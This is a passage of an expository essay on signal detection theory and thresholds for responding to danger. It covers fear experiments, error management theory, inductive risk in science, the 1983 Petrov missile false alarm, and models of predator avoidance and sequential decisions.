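When danger becomes more common, the optimal threshold falls. In *The impact of prior and ongoing threat on the false alarm threshold*, Papini, Dunsmoor and Smits tested whether people under threat become more ready to respond. They ran two experiments, each with 90 students randomly assigned to three groups of 30. In the first experiment, the students learned to tell an angry face, the target, from the same man's neutral face. For two groups, a scream and a mild electric shock to the fingers followed the target. The third group heard only a neutral tone.

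After a ten-minute break, the students saw 11 versions of the face, ranging from neutral to angry in steps of 10%. They had to say whether each exactly matched the target. One group still received the scream and shock after the target, and the other two now received nothing. The researchers estimated how similar to the target a face had to be before students said yes half the time.

The group under continuing threat reached that point 8.2 percentage points earlier than the group that had never been threatened (95% confidence interval 6.4 to 10.1), and 7.6 points earlier than the group whose threat had ended. For faces about 76% similar to the target, its false-alarm rate was 19 percentage points higher than that of the never-threatened group. Its hit rate and ability to tell neighbouring faces apart were about the same. This pattern is consistent with a lower criterion and unchanged sensitivity.

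The second experiment used blends of two different men with neutral expressions, and its results are harder to interpret. Continuing threat lowered the halfway point by 4.4 points compared with no threat, but a threat that had ended lowered it by 5.0. The students under continuing threat also told the faces apart less precisely and recognised the true target only 88% of the time, compared with 97% in the unthreatened group. Someone who only says yes more readily should recognise the target at least as often as before. The threat therefore seems to have impaired the students' ability to tell the faces apart, either in addition to making them say yes more readily or instead of it.

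Neither experiment shows that people move to the *optimal* threshold. Saying yes didn't prevent the shock, so a student gained nothing by saying it more readily. The first result fits a defence that becomes easier to trigger whenever danger is near, whether or not that helps. But the signal after the target could also explain it, because only the group under continuing threat still got one, and it reminded them which face was the target. A group that kept hearing the harmless tone would have separated the effect of the threat from that of the reminder.

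### Can the principle excuse any amount of fear?

The more harm a miss does, the lower the threshold should be, so anyone can defend an animal's nervousness by assuming that a miss would do more harm. Unless someone measures the harm from misses and false alarms, no amount of fear would be evidence against the principle.

Nesse writes that he could find no data for any natural defence on how cues from danger and from harmless causes are distributed. He still infers from how much needless anxiety people feel that anxiety must be a small burden compared with the harms it prevents. This inference assumes that people feel about the right amount of anxiety, which is the point in dispute.

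Patten (2018), in *The "Clinician's illusion" and the epidemiology, diagnosis and treatment of depressive disorders*, applies the principle to depression and meets the same difficulty. His model treats a depressive episode as an all-or-nothing defence against severe life events. When he sets the harm an episode does equal to the harm it prevents, the highest threshold he tries is always best. When the harm prevented is ten times as large, low thresholds are better where severe events are common and high ones where they are rare. Patten chose these values for illustration, so the results show how depression would behave if it were an effective defence that did little harm, but not that it is one.

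Researchers can, however, measure some of the missing quantities. Nesse suggests giving animals increasing doses of a bacterial toxin and recording the dose at which fever begins, or doing the same with vomiting and poisons in the gut. The principle also does not imply that defenses are excessive in general. As EvMed Review explains in its account of a 2017 paper by Metcalf, Tate and Graham, an immune system that responds too readily attacks the body's own tissues. False alarms there do serious harm, so the best threshold is higher.

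Severe anxiety is also harmful. *Adaptive behavior can produce maladaptive anxiety due to individual differences in experience* (Meacham and Bergstrom, 2016) cites an estimate that in one year 4% of Americans had an anxiety disorder bad enough to cause work disability, substantial limitation or more than 30 days unable to fill their usual role. Such a disorder does far more harm than the loss of a hundred calories, even if a brief fright does not. Nesse himself warns doctors not to withhold treatment because of a simple belief that defences are always useful.

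### Partial protection and unequal fear

The lion example also assumes that fleeing gives complete protection, but the general rule in Nesse's *What's Your Law?* (2004) doesn't. Partial protection lowers the share of alarms that are false less than one might expect. If running prevents only half the damage, the deer should run from 9% of harmless rustles instead of 16%, and 92% of its alarms are false instead of 95%. If running prevents only a tenth of the damage, the deer should run from 1.4% of harmless rustles, but 77% of its alarms are still false.

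Meacham and Bergstrom object that the principle explains why a normal person has false alarms, but not why a minority has far too many while most people have about the right number. About 15% of people have an anxiety disorder at some point in their lives. If selection had simply set human thresholds low, everyone would be jumpy. Their explanation is that a run of bad luck can lead even an ideal learner to stop finding out whether a danger is real.

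Nesse explains panic disorder as a feedback loop in an adjustable threshold. After a narrow escape from a predator, an animal does well to lower its threshold, because predators are evidently nearby. But people react to a panic attack as if they had met a real danger, so a false alarm also lowers the threshold and makes another false alarm more likely. Patten's simulation shows a slower version. An agent that meets four severe events early on lowers its threshold and keeps responding when there is no threat, long after the events have stopped.

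Both explanations concern thresholds that have gone wrong, so they add to the smoke detector principle without contradicting it. They do limit its use in diagnosis. One panic attack in a supermarket doesn't show whether the threshold is well set, and even a patient whose last twenty attacks were all false alarms might have a well-set one. A better test is to find the weakest cue that sets off an attack and ask whether the chance of danger, given that cue, justifies the cost of responding.

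### The Soviet missile warning of 1983

On 26 September 1983 Stanislav Petrov was on duty at a Soviet early-warning centre near Moscow when the computers indicated that the United States had launched a missile. Four more warnings followed, and the system rated the reliability of the alert as "highest". Petrov telephoned army headquarters and reported a malfunction. Thirty years later he told the BBC that he had never been sure and had thought the odds were 50-50 (*Stanislav Petrov*, 2013). He learned that he was right when 23 minutes had passed without an explosion. The broadcaster RFE/RL reports that a satellite had registered sunlight reflected from cloud tops as a launch, and that the program meant to filter out such reflections had failed.

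The rule compares what a response gains when the threat is real with what it loses when there is none, so the severity of a nuclear attack does not by itself justify a low threshold for launching. A Soviet launch would not have stopped American missiles already in flight, though it might have saved some Soviet weapons from destruction on the ground or hit American weapons still in their silos. Launching on a false alarm would have started a nuclear war. If the loss from a mistaken launch is 99 times the gain from a justified one, the probability of an attack has to exceed 99% before launching is better. The deer should run at a probability of 1% because it gains 99 times as much by fleeing a real threat as it loses by fleeing when there is none. At Petrov's even odds, a launch would have been right only if it gained more in a real attack than it lost in a false alarm.

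Petrov also had reason to doubt the evidence. Physics Today's *Nuclear false alarm* reports that he expected the United States to open a war with a barrage large enough to cripple the Soviet Union, not with five missiles. The computer gave the alert its top rating, but a fault was more likely than an attack to produce a report of five missiles, so the likelihood ratio favoured a fault. He also distrusted the new satellites. Ground radar showed nothing, but it would not have picked up real missiles until some minutes later.

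Petrov's own choice, however, was about what to report. Passing on a possible warning normally does little harm, so the smoke detector principle implies that an officer who thinks an attack is as likely as not should report it. The harm from a false report depends on how commanders respond. The BBC describes a retaliatory strike as almost certain in the political climate of 1983. But Soviet plans called for waiting until nuclear weapons had exploded on Soviet territory, and at least three levels of command stood between Petrov's post and a decision. Reporting a possible attack would have been a reasonable policy if the commanders would have kept to those plans, but if they would have launched on his word, a false report would have been as disastrous as a false launch.

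The National Security Archive's *The 3 A.M. Phone Call* traces several false warnings that American forces received in 1979 and 1980 to computer tests and worn-out chips. Bomber and missile crews took some alert measures, but nobody launched a missile. The threshold for an alert can be much lower than for a launch, since commanders can call off an alert. But an alert still carries risks. After the false warning of 9 November 1979, the Soviet leadership complained to Washington of the "extreme danger" of such errors. Soviet commanders who saw American forces go on alert could not easily have known that a computer test was the cause, and might have thought the Americans were preparing to attack.

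## Whether the cost of an error should change belief or only action

In the optimal rule, the costs of errors determine how probable a threat must be before an observer should respond, but not how probable the observer should think it is. Some psychologists doubt that people keep these two judgements separate, and argue that evolution has biased beliefs themselves towards the less costly error. Some philosophers argue that nobody can accept a hypothesis, or even know something, without regard to the cost of being wrong.

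### One belief, two right actions

Ana and Ben are walking along a path when they see a dark, curved shape in the grass ahead. Based on its outline and how often they have met snakes here, both estimate a 2% chance that it is a venomous snake. Leaving the path is completely safe and would cost either of them 1 unit of effort. Ana is wearing sandals, and walking into a snake would cost her 100 units. Ben's thick boots would stop most bites, so the same accident would cost him 10 units on average.

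If Ana walks on, her expected loss is 0.02 × 100, or 2 units, so she should leave the path. Ben's expected loss is 0.02 × 10, or 0.2 units, so he should walk on. The posterior threshold for leaving the path is 1% for Ana and 10% for Ben. If they swapped footwear, they should also swap actions, even though neither would have learned anything about the grass.

Ana's actions are biased in the sense that nearly all her errors are false alarms, which account for 49 of every 50 detours she makes at this probability. Her belief isn't biased, because one in 50 such shapes really is a snake.

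Ana could also reach the right action through a wrong belief. Suppose she leaves the path only when she thinks a snake is more likely than not, but overestimates the odds of a snake 99-fold. She would take a true probability of 1% for 50%, and the 2% for 67%, so on this path her choices would match those of the accurate Ana. But she would also accept an even bet that the shape was a snake, and would lose such bets 49 times out of 50. If Ben trusted her estimate, he would make a needless detour. And if she put on boots, she would have to change her opinion about the grass to keep acting well.

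### Error management theory

Error management theory holds that natural selection has nevertheless favoured biased judgement. Haselton and Buss (2000), in *Error Management Theory*, argue that misses and false alarms have almost never done equal harm to survival and reproduction. If one error did more harm over many generations, selection would favour judgement that leaned towards the other. People today should therefore have inherited a separate bias for each kind of judgement where the harms were unequal.

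Their main case is courtship. A man who wrongly thought a woman was interested in him wasted some time, but a man who overlooked real interest lost a chance to have a child. They argue that the worse mistake for a woman was to trust a man who then left her to raise a child alone. They predicted that men overestimate women's sexual interest and that women underestimate men's commitment.

In Haselton and Buss's larger study, 289 undergraduates rated how likely various behaviours, such as smiling repeatedly at someone at a party, were to signal a wish for sex. The scale ran from −3 (extremely unlikely) to +3 (extremely likely). Since nobody can measure intentions directly, Haselton and Buss compared men's ratings of women with women's ratings of themselves, which might be too low, and of other women, which might be too high. Men's average rating of women was 0.12, above women's ratings of other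 women (−0.34) and of themselves (−1.69). On a similar scale for commitment, women's average rating of men was −1.27, below men's ratings of other men (−0.99) and of themselves (0.55). Men's ratings of women's commitment fell between women's ratings of themselves and of other women, so the students didn't misjudge the opposite sex about everything.

The theory also predicts that men should not overestimate their sisters' sexual interest, because they have no mating opportunity to miss. The 59 men with eligible sisters rated their sisters' interest much lower than other women's, at −1.03 against 0.02. But 72 women rated their brothers lower than other men by an even larger margin, −0.50 against 1.37, and Haselton and Buss had made no prediction about brothers. People may just dislike thinking of a sibling as looking for sex. If so, the ratings of sisters are weak evidence about the costs of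 errors.

The main result has a weakness too. Men's ratings of women exceeded women's ratings of other women by less than half a point on a seven-point scale, and each rater has to decide how probable something must be to get a given rating. Men may call a woman's interest "somewhat likely" at a lower probability than women do, so the two sexes could hold the same belief and still give different ratings.

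### Is the belief biased, or only the action?

Haselton and Nettle (2006), in *The Paranoid Optimist*, extended the theory to many other judgements, including fear of snakes, avoidance of sick people and excessive optimism about one's own projects. In one of their models, an animal has to tell snakes from sticks. Sticks are nine times as common, a false alarm costs 1 unit and a miss costs up to 50. They write that when a miss costs 50, the animal should adopt the belief that an object is a snake even though a stick is "over five times more likely" given the evidence.

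That figure is wrong because it leaves out the base rate. At the threshold, the evidence is over five times as probable if the object is a stick as if it is a snake. Since sticks are also nine times as common, the object is about 50 times as likely to be a stick as a snake. The animal should move away once the posterior probability of a snake reaches about 2%.

Haselton and Nettle define adopting a belief as "behaving or reasoning as if the corresponding proposition were true". This lets them say that an animal believes there is a snake even when it gives that only a 2% chance, which would otherwise be an odd thing to say. By their definition, Ana believes there is a snake as soon as she steps off the path, although she could sensibly bet 40 units to win 1 that there isn't one.

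McKay and Efferson (2010), in *The Subtleties of Error Management*, object that this definition merges belief with action, and that much of the evidence for the theory concerns only action. In their example, the actor George Clooney loses so much by missing a willing partner, and so little by being slapped, that a 1% chance of success is enough for him to approach a woman. If 2% of women are interested and he knows it, he will approach every woman he meets without holding any false belief, and 98% will reject him. If error management theory claimed only that such behaviour is beneficial, it would add little to the ordinary theory of expected payoffs.

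People judge a sound that is growing louder to be closer than a fading sound at the same distance. Haselton and Nettle's explanation is that getting ready too early for an approaching object does less harm than getting ready too late. McKay and Efferson reply that it is even better to estimate the arrival time correctly and then get ready early. A person who knows that a ball will arrive in three seconds can duck after two, and can also catch it if that becomes the better choice.

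A biased belief does further harm if the observer's threshold already accounts for the costs. If Ana overestimates the odds of a snake tenfold and still uses her 1% threshold, she will leave the path whenever the true probability exceeds about 0.1%. At that probability, she loses 1 unit to avoid an expected loss of 0.1, because she has counted the cost of a bite twice.

Researchers can't usually tell from behaviour alone whether a belief is biased. McKay and Efferson show with a simple model that a person will respond more often after coming to think that the threat is more probable, that a miss is worse than a false alarm, or that the difference between them is larger. To reveal a bias, an experiment has to make accurate and biased beliefs lead to different choices. McKay and Efferson discuss a study by Andreas Wilke and Clark Barrett (2009) in which people searching for fruit in a computer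 game had to guess whether the next place would contain any. The players expected runs of luck, though the outcomes were as random as coin tosses. Every way of guessing wins equally often in such a game, so a player with accurate beliefs could have guessed the same way.

McKay and Efferson suggest telling the players that 50 places with fruit and 50 empty ones will come in random order. After two finds, only 48 of the remaining 98 places contain fruit, so an accurate player would bet that the next place is empty. A player who kept betting on fruit would do worse, which would be much better evidence of a biased belief.

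They accept that the evidence on courtship goes beyond behaviour, since men and women who observed the same women gave different ratings. But the men and women might have had different experiences before the study and drawn reasonable conclusions from them.

### When a biased belief could be worth having

If accurate beliefs with a shifted threshold for action work at least as well as biased beliefs, something else must explain why selection would produce the bias. McKay and Efferson think selection could do so if accurate beliefs were unattainable, for example because the brain tissue needed to form them used too much energy.

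*The evolution of error* (Johnson, Blumstein and colleagues, 2013) lists several such reasons. Animals often can't keep track of the probabilities and costs, and combining them takes effort and can go wrong. A biased belief might also take fewer resources to maintain, be quicker to act on or evolve more easily from an existing brain. Selection can also leave a bias in place if every small change away from it makes the animal worse off, even though a larger change would make it better off.

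These are reasons why biased beliefs could have evolved, but they don't establish that any particular belief did. Johnson and colleagues add that people are poor at updating probabilities by Bayes' rule. That makes errors likely, but it doesn't explain why they would favour the less harmful mistake. McKay and Efferson also see a tension with the rest of evolutionary psychology. A general-purpose mind might have to accept poor estimates in one area to get good ones in another, but evolutionary psychologists usually hold that the mind consists of specialised parts, which selection could have tuned separately.

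Another reply is that action may be tied to belief. If an animal could flee only when it believed a predator was probably there, it would have to overestimate a 2% chance in order to flee. In people, beliefs can also motivate. Haselton and Nettle cite research on men with HIV who overestimated how far they could control the disease, and whose optimism encouraged them to look after their health. If an accurate estimate would have made them give up, they were better off with the illusion, though someone who could keep trying at low odds wouldn't need it.

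In *On evolutionary explanations of cognitive biases*, Marshall, Trimmer and colleagues (2013) agree that biased beliefs can be optimal. They argue that an evolutionary explanation has to include the mechanisms that determine behaviour and the limits these impose, and that earlier proposals did not adequately account for either.

The evidence for biased action is stronger. *The evolution of distorted beliefs vs. mistaken choices under asymmetric error costs* (Efferson, McKay and Fehr, 2020) combined a model with a behavioural experiment. Both supported the view that when one error is currently worse than the other, people make more of the less serious error to avoid the more serious one. In the model, an inherited bias could also distort beliefs, but beliefs often evolved in the correct direction unless the bias was strong.

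### Accepting a hypothesis

Scientists face Ana and Ben's problem on behalf of other people, because those who use a finding may have very different things to lose. The philosopher Richard Rudner argued in *The Scientist Qua Scientist Makes Value Judgments* (1953) that scientists can't leave these losses out of account. His argument, now known as the argument from inductive risk, has four premises:

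1. Scientists accept and reject hypotheses as part of their work.
2. The evidence never makes a hypothesis certain.
3. To accept a hypothesis is therefore to judge that the evidence for it is strong enough.
4. How strong it needs to be depends on how bad a mistake would be, and this is often a moral question.

Rudner concluded that scientists make value judgements as part of doing science. In his example, people should demand stronger evidence that a drug contains no lethal dose of a toxic ingredient than that a batch of belt buckles has no defects.

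Isaac Levi rejected the fourth premise. He agreed that scientists accept hypotheses, but thought that only scientific values, such as simplicity and explanatory scope, should determine how much evidence they require. Richard Jeffrey rejected the first premise in *Valuation and Acceptance of Scientific Hypotheses* (1956). On his view, scientists should report how probable a hypothesis is and leave others to decide what to do about it. A herpetologist who told Ana and Ben that the probability of a snake was 2% would have given both what they needed, whereas a verdict that there was no snake would have suited only Ben.

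Rudner anticipated this reply. He argued that a scientist who reports a probability of 2% has still accepted the hypothesis that the probability is 2%, and that the evidence for this hypothesis is uncertain too. His argument is not very convincing, because Ana can be 2% confident that there is a snake without first accepting a hypothesis about her own confidence, and a scientist who is unsure of a figure can give a range.

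Heather Douglas gave a better answer in *Inductive Risk and Values in Science* (2000). Before scientists have any probability to report, they have to make many yes-or-no choices, such as whether to record a tissue sample as malignant. Suppose a pathologist with a d′ of 2 examines 100 samples, of which 20 are malignant. If she is reluctant to call a sample malignant and sets her criterion at +1, she will record about 12 as malignant. If she thinks missing a tumour is worse and sets it at −1, she will record about 60. Any probability calculated from her count will depend on which error she thought was worse, even if her final report doesn't accept or reject anything.

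Jeffrey's policy still works in this example if the person classifying the samples also reports their hit rate and false-alarm rate. A reader could then use either count to work out that 20 samples were malignant. But learning those rates requires an independent way to identify the malignant samples. Douglas's other example is harder for Jeffrey. When researchers estimate the danger of a small dose of a poison, they may have to assume either that harm falls in proportion to the dose or that it disappears below a certain level. Nobody can look up how often that choice is wrong. The researchers can still give the results under both assumptions, which makes the results depend less on their own values.

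### Putting numbers on inductive risk

Kaivanto and Steel (2019), in *Adjusting Inferential Thresholds to Reflect Non-Epistemic Values*, take Rudner's conclusion as given and use signal detection theory to work out where the threshold should be. In one example, a tuberculosis test with a d′ of 1, they assume that finding a real case does 400 times as much good as a false alarm does harm.

| Population | Base rate | Best false-alarm rate | Hit rate |
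|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 0.05% | about 2% | about 13% |
| Romania | 0.12% | about 10% | about 40% |
| Lusaka province, Zambia | 0.87% | about 78% | about 96% |

The costs are the same in each row, so the differences come from the base rate. Kaivanto and Steel point out that philosophers writing about inductive risk had almost ignored base rates. Some had argued that the usual 5% limit on false alarms in science is too strict when misses are much worse. But if a miss is ten times as bad as a false alarm and d′ is 2, the 5% limit is optimal when about one in 37 of the hypotheses tested is true. If fewer are true, the limit should be stricter.

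The calculation can also show how much weight a threshold gives to different people's interests. Kaivanto and Steel cite a finding that tuberculosis was 15 times as common in the prisons of Rio de Janeiro state as in the state's general population. If doctors used the threshold for the general population in the prisons, they would be acting as though a missed case there mattered about a fifteenth as much as one outside, relative to a false alarm. They might do this unintentionally, by using the threshold they already had.

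Someone still has to supply the costs. The ratio of 400 comes from a 1971 study by Lee Lusted, who based it on a physician's attitudes to correct and mistaken diagnoses. His list of what to value included the benefit to patients and society, but also the physician's fee, reputation and self-esteem. A patient might well object to a threshold that reflected the last three.

Signal detection theory supports part of each side's position in the philosophical dispute. Rudner is right that the costs of error matter if accepting a hypothesis means acting as though it were true, but Jeffrey is right that they don't affect how probable the hypothesis is. The word "accept" can refer to either the action or the judgment of probability, much as "adopting a belief" can in Haselton and Nettle's model.

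### Whether knowledge depends on the stakes

Some philosophers, including Jeremy Fantl, Matthew McGrath and Jason Stanley, go further and argue that the stakes can affect what a person knows. This view is called pragmatic encroachment. In a standard example, a woman considers on Friday whether to put off a deposit until Saturday. She remembers that her bank was open on a Saturday two weeks ago. If little depends on the deposit, it seems natural to say that she knows the bank will be open. If she will lose her house unless the money arrives this weekend, it seems that she doesn't know and ought to check.

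The argument behind the example assumes that people may act on what they know. With her house at stake, she may not simply act on the assumption that the bank will be open. So she doesn't know that it will be, even though her evidence hasn't changed.

The main objection is that knowledge would then come and go for reasons that have nothing to do with the truth. The woman could come to know the bank's opening hours by learning that her lender had extended the deadline. If a 98% probability is ever enough for knowledge, Ana might come to know that there was no snake in the grass by putting on a pair of boots. Critics say instead that the woman knows in both cases, or in neither, and that the deadline changes only whether she should check before acting. Defenders answer that knowledge would then matter little, since a person could know something and still not be entitled to rely on it. The optimal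 rule doesn't depend on who is right, because Ana needs only the probability and the costs to apply it.

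## When the danger will return, and when one can wait

The optimal rule assumes that each rustle occurs in isolation. But a deer that runs from a rustle caused by the wind has to make up the lost grazing later, when the wolves are still around. It can also often listen for another second before it decides. Repeated danger can reverse the direction in which the best threshold moves, and the chance to wait replaces the single threshold with a choice between running, ignoring the sound and continuing to listen.

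### More predators, less fleeing

Trimmer, Ehlman and colleagues (2017), in *The erroneous signals of detection theory*, model an animal that makes a long series of decisions. The animal uses one unit of reserves in each time step and gains two if it forages, so its reserves rise by one when it forages and fall by one when it flees. It dies if it forages while a predator is present or if its reserves reach zero, and it can reproduce once they reach ten. A predator is present with the same probability in every step, and before each decision the animal receives a noisy signal with a d′ of 2. Trimmer and colleagues call this approach state-dependent detection theory because the animal has a separate threshold for each level of reserves. When it is close to starving, it needs a stronger signal before it flees.

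The model determines the payoff of each outcome, which is the animal's chance of eventually reproducing from the reserves it has left. Suppose that a predator is present in 10% of steps and that the animal has five units of reserves. If it flees, it drops to four units and has a 0.8555 chance of reproducing. If it forages safely, it rises to six units and has a 0.9043 chance. If it forages next to a predator, it has no chance. A needless flight therefore lowers its chance of reproducing by about 5 percentage points, and a necessary one raises it by about 86.

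If these payoffs stay fixed while predators become more common, the classic rule gives the usual answer that the animal should flee much more readily. Under this rule, the best threshold, measured from the average harmless signal so that the midpoint is at 1, falls from 1.04 when predators are present in 5% of steps to 0.26 when they are present in 20%. In the full model, the best threshold rises over the same range, so the animal should flee less readily.

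The two answers differ because the payoffs are forecasts of the animal's future, and more predators make that future worse. An animal that flees only postpones its foraging to an equally dangerous step, and it must also replace the unit it lost. Where predators are rare, it can flee from a doubtful signal and still have plenty of fairly safe chances to catch up.

McNamara and Trimmer (2019), in *Sequential choices using signal detection theory can reverse classical predictions*, obtain the same reversal from a simpler model without starvation, in which one threshold is best at every level of reserves. Let θ be the probability that the animal ever raises its reserves by one unit. In a given step, it forages and survives with probability b, which gains the unit at once. With probability a it flees, and then it has to gain two units to get to the same place. So

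θ = b + aθ²

and the best threshold is the one that makes θ as large as possible. If no predator is present, foraging gains the unit for certain, while fleeing leaves only a θ² chance of reaching the same level later. A needless flight therefore loses 1 − θ². If a predator is present, fleeing gains θ², because foraging would be fatal. By the rule L/(L + G), the animal should flee when the posterior probability of a predator exceeds 1 − θ².

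If predators are present in 5% of steps and nothing else kills the animal, θ is 0.990, and the animal should flee once the posterior probability of a predator reaches 2%. If predators are present in 20% of steps, θ falls to 0.931 and the threshold rises to 13%. The prior odds of a predator rise nearly fivefold, but the odds at which the animal should flee rise more than sevenfold, so it needs a stronger signal before fleeing.

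The table gives the best signal threshold in this model, again measured from the average harmless signal. In the last column, the animal also has a 1% chance per step of dying from something it can't influence, such as disease.

| Steps with a predator | Best threshold, no other deaths | Best threshold, 1% other deaths |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.49 | 1.56 |
| 5% | 0.54 | 1.06 |
| 10% | 0.61 | 0.94 |
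| 20% | 0.76 | 0.93 |
| 30% | 0.92 | 1.02 |

Without other causes of death, the threshold rises throughout the column, but behaviour changes only modestly. When the share of steps with a predator rises from 5% to 20%, the animal's false-alarm rate falls from 30% to 22% and its hit rate from 93% to 89%. It still flees slightly more often, in 36% of steps instead of 33%, because there are more predators to flee from. A biologist who only counted flights would wrongly conclude that the animal had become readier to flee.

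### When the classic result returns

Other causes of death make a large difference. Trimmer and colleagues illustrate this with death rates of 50% or more per step, but the last column of the table shows that 1% is enough. The best threshold then falls until predators are present in about 15% of steps, and rises after that. If only predators can kill the animal, it has unlimited time and can flee even from weak signals. Disease makes time valuable, so when predators are rare the animal should keep foraging unless the signal is strong. As predators become more common, strong signals are more often real, and the classic effect takes over: the animal should flee from weaker signals. Once predators are very common, the threshold rises because the animal can't keep fleeing and still grow.

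Every wild animal can die of something other than a predator, so the reversal should mainly appear where predators are common compared with those other dangers. If wolves caused 1% of the rustles a deer heard, and the deer had a 1% chance of dying from another cause between one rustle and the next, it would be well on the classic side. It might not be if other deaths were much rarer.

The classic result also holds again if fleeing doesn't reduce reserves, because the animal then doesn't have to face extra danger to rebuild them. If it also couldn't die from any other cause, it could wait indefinitely for a moment of almost perfect safety.

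How long the danger lasts also matters. Trimmer and colleagues modelled a world that switches between a more and a less dangerous state. When each state tends to last, an animal's threshold for fleeing should be higher in the more dangerous one. When the danger will probably pass soon, the animal should flee readily and feed afterwards. A deer should therefore flee more readily from a wolf pack crossing the wood this afternoon than from one that has settled there for the winter.

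Trimmer and colleagues also find the reversal under other aims, including surviving a fixed period, such as a small bird's winter, and living as long as possible. Plentiful food also has opposite effects in the two models. Under the classic rule, it should make an animal less ready to flee, because the animal loses more by fleeing needlessly, whereas in the repeated model it should make the animal more ready to flee, because the animal can easily replace what it loses.

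They call the conventional view "thoroughly misleading", which is too strong. McNamara and Trimmer write more carefully that the theory is "perfectly sound" when the payoffs of a single decision are fixed. They add that Getty pointed out in 1995 that payoffs can depend on how common the danger is. The likelihood-ratio rule holds at every step of both models. The mistake is to use one table of payoffs for two environments in which the same outcome leads to different futures. One table is usually enough for a smoke detector, since leaving the house because of burnt toast doesn't force anyone to spend more time near fires later.

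### The risk allocation hypothesis

Behavioural ecologists had already made a similar prediction by considering how an animal divides its day. In *Temporal variation in danger drives antipredator behavior*, Lima and Bednekoff (1999) proposed the risk allocation hypothesis, which holds that an animal's response to danger depends on how much of the time danger is present as well as on how great it is. Suppose a deer needs to graze for six hours a day. If wolves are nearby for four hours, it can hide for all four and still graze in safety. If they are nearby for twenty hours, it has only four safe hours and must graze for at least two with wolves nearby. Ferrari, Sih and Chivers (2009), in *The paradox of risk allocation*, note that many behavioural ecologists find this counterintuitive.

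Fish provide some of the best support. According to *Risk Allocation in Anti-Predator Behavior* (2010), an encyclopedia entry, cichlids in experiments consistently respond less to a given danger after frequent high risk. Trimmer and colleagues cite an experiment in which cichlids used to high risk reacted less to every concentration of an alarm chemical. They also cite a review that found mixed evidence across species, with better agreement when experimenters gave the animals more time to learn how dangerous their surroundings were.

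In *Risk allocation in a freshwater gastropod*, Meuthen (2025) tested the hypothesis on snails that had lived with the same level of risk since hatching. For 28 days, one group regularly received an extract of crushed snails, which snails treat as a sign that a predator is killing others nearby. The other group received plain water. Meuthen then gave each tank either the extract or water and counted the snails that crawled out of the water, which is how this species escapes. The final test covered 373 snails in 64 tanks.

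Among snails raised in safety, the proportion out of the water rose from 6.9% before the test dose to 12.5% after it. Among snails raised under high risk, it barely changed, from 10.5% to 10.3%. This difference between the groups was about the same whether the dose was extract or water. Meuthen suggests that the vibration from opening the lid may have seemed dangerous. The two groups also didn't differ significantly in how many snails were out of the water before or after the dose. The snails raised under risk reacted less, but the experiment doesn't show that they had a higher threshold for leaving dangerous water.

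Meuthen's snails also had as much food as they could eat. In the models of Trimmer and McNamara, the reversal appears only if fleeing uses up reserves, so well-fed snails are a poor test of it. In an earlier experiment that Meuthen cites, a marine snail behaved partly as the hypothesis predicts, but only when starved. Starving the animals, or at least rationing their food, would make future tests more informative.

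*Wild crickets can adjust escaping speed under varying predation cues* also reports support for risk allocation, on the grounds that the hypothesis predicts responses that depend on context. The classic rule also predicts such responses. To tell the two apart, researchers have to give animals from safer and more dangerous backgrounds the same ambiguous signal and see which group responds more readily.

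Some experiments of that kind suggest the opposite. *Embryonic background risk promotes the survival of tadpoles facing surface predators* describes it as known that repeated exposure to alarm chemicals, without information about which predator is responsible, causes a general fear of unfamiliar things. Thapa, Salahinejad and colleagues (2024), in *Background predation risk induces anxiety-like behaviour and predator neophobia in zebrafish*, report a similar fear of new predator cues in fish. These animals may have learned that the world is dangerous without ever running short of food, and an animal in that position loses little by fleeing. The tadpole researchers, for instance, added the chemicals to the water around the eggs, before the tadpoles had to feed themselves.

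Beauchamp and Ruxton (2011), in *A reassessment of the predation risk allocation hypothesis*, doubt that the hypothesis applies as widely as first thought, partly because animals may not be able to track how danger changes over time. Luttbeg (2015), in *Re-examining the causes and meaning of the risk allocation hypothesis*, found in simulations that they may not need to track it. The predicted pattern appeared even when animals received fairly unreliable information, and it hardly depended on how common danger had been where their rules evolved. Their current energy and the number of feeding periods left in the season drove the pattern. An animal that has lost a lot of feeding time gets hungry and takes risks, whether or not it expects more predators tomorrow.

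If hunger is the whole explanation, the effect should disappear when experimenters bring animals from both backgrounds to the same weight and give them the same time to feed. If animals also learn how dangerous their surroundings are and adjust to that, as in McNamara and Trimmer's model, some of the effect should remain. The answer matters because animal welfare researchers use reactions to ambiguous signals to judge how threatened an animal feels. Trimmer and colleagues argue that the more easily startled of two animals may perceive its world as safer. Because the evidence is mixed, a startle response alone doesn't justify concluding that an animal feels either more threatened or safer.

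### Listening for longer

Payoffs can also change while the observer is still deciding. Biegler and Brandtzæg (2024), in *Time-variant payoffs and signal detection theory*, show that such changes can reverse the direction of the best bias too. A deer that waits to hear more gets better evidence, but if there is a wolf, the wolf will be closer by then and running will be less likely to work.

The mathematics of waiting began with the sequential test, which the statistician Abraham Wald developed during the Second World War. The observer multiplies together the likelihood ratios of the observations so far and stops when the product passes an upper or a lower limit, so the number of observations isn't fixed in advance. A deer following this rule would run at the upper limit, return to grazing at the lower one, and keep listening in between.

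Suppose successive sounds are independent and each has a d′ of 1. The deer is willing to run from 5% of harmless disturbances and to miss 1% of wolves. By Wald's approximate formulas, it should run once the sounds it has heard are about 20 times as probable with a wolf as without one, and dismiss them once they are about 95 times as probable without a wolf as with one. It needs stronger evidence to dismiss a threat than to flee because it tolerates fewer misses than false alarms. On average, it decides after about six sounds when there is a wolf and about eight when there isn't. A deer that always listened to the same number of sounds would need 16 to make so few errors.

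In 1948 Wald and Jacob Wolfowitz proved that no other test with error rates this low needs fewer observations on average, whether or not there is a threat. Psychologists use a continuous version, the drift-diffusion model, in which the evidence fluctuates between two boundaries until it reaches one. *Optimizing sequential decisions in the drift-diffusion model* reports that the model fits people's choices and nerve-cell activity remarkably well when successive trials are independent, though it leaves out much of how animals decide in nature. McNamara and Trimmer expect some of its predictions would also change if the observer had to face the same danger again.

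Wald's proof treats every observation as an equal loss. But the deer loses only a mouthful of grass by listening for a second if there is no wolf, and may lose its life if there is one. It may therefore do better not to listen at all. *On the Evolution and Optimality of Mood States* works out when an animal should approach a possible predator, avoid it or wait for more information. The animal should flee immediately if a predator is probable enough, approach immediately if one is extremely improbable, and wait only if the probability is in between.

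The sequential test assumes that the wolf is either there from the start or not there at all. More often, a wolf arrives at some unknown moment while the deer is grazing safely. Statisticians call this quickest change detection. There are no separate harmless occasions to count, so they measure the average time between false alarms and weigh this against the delay in noticing a real change.

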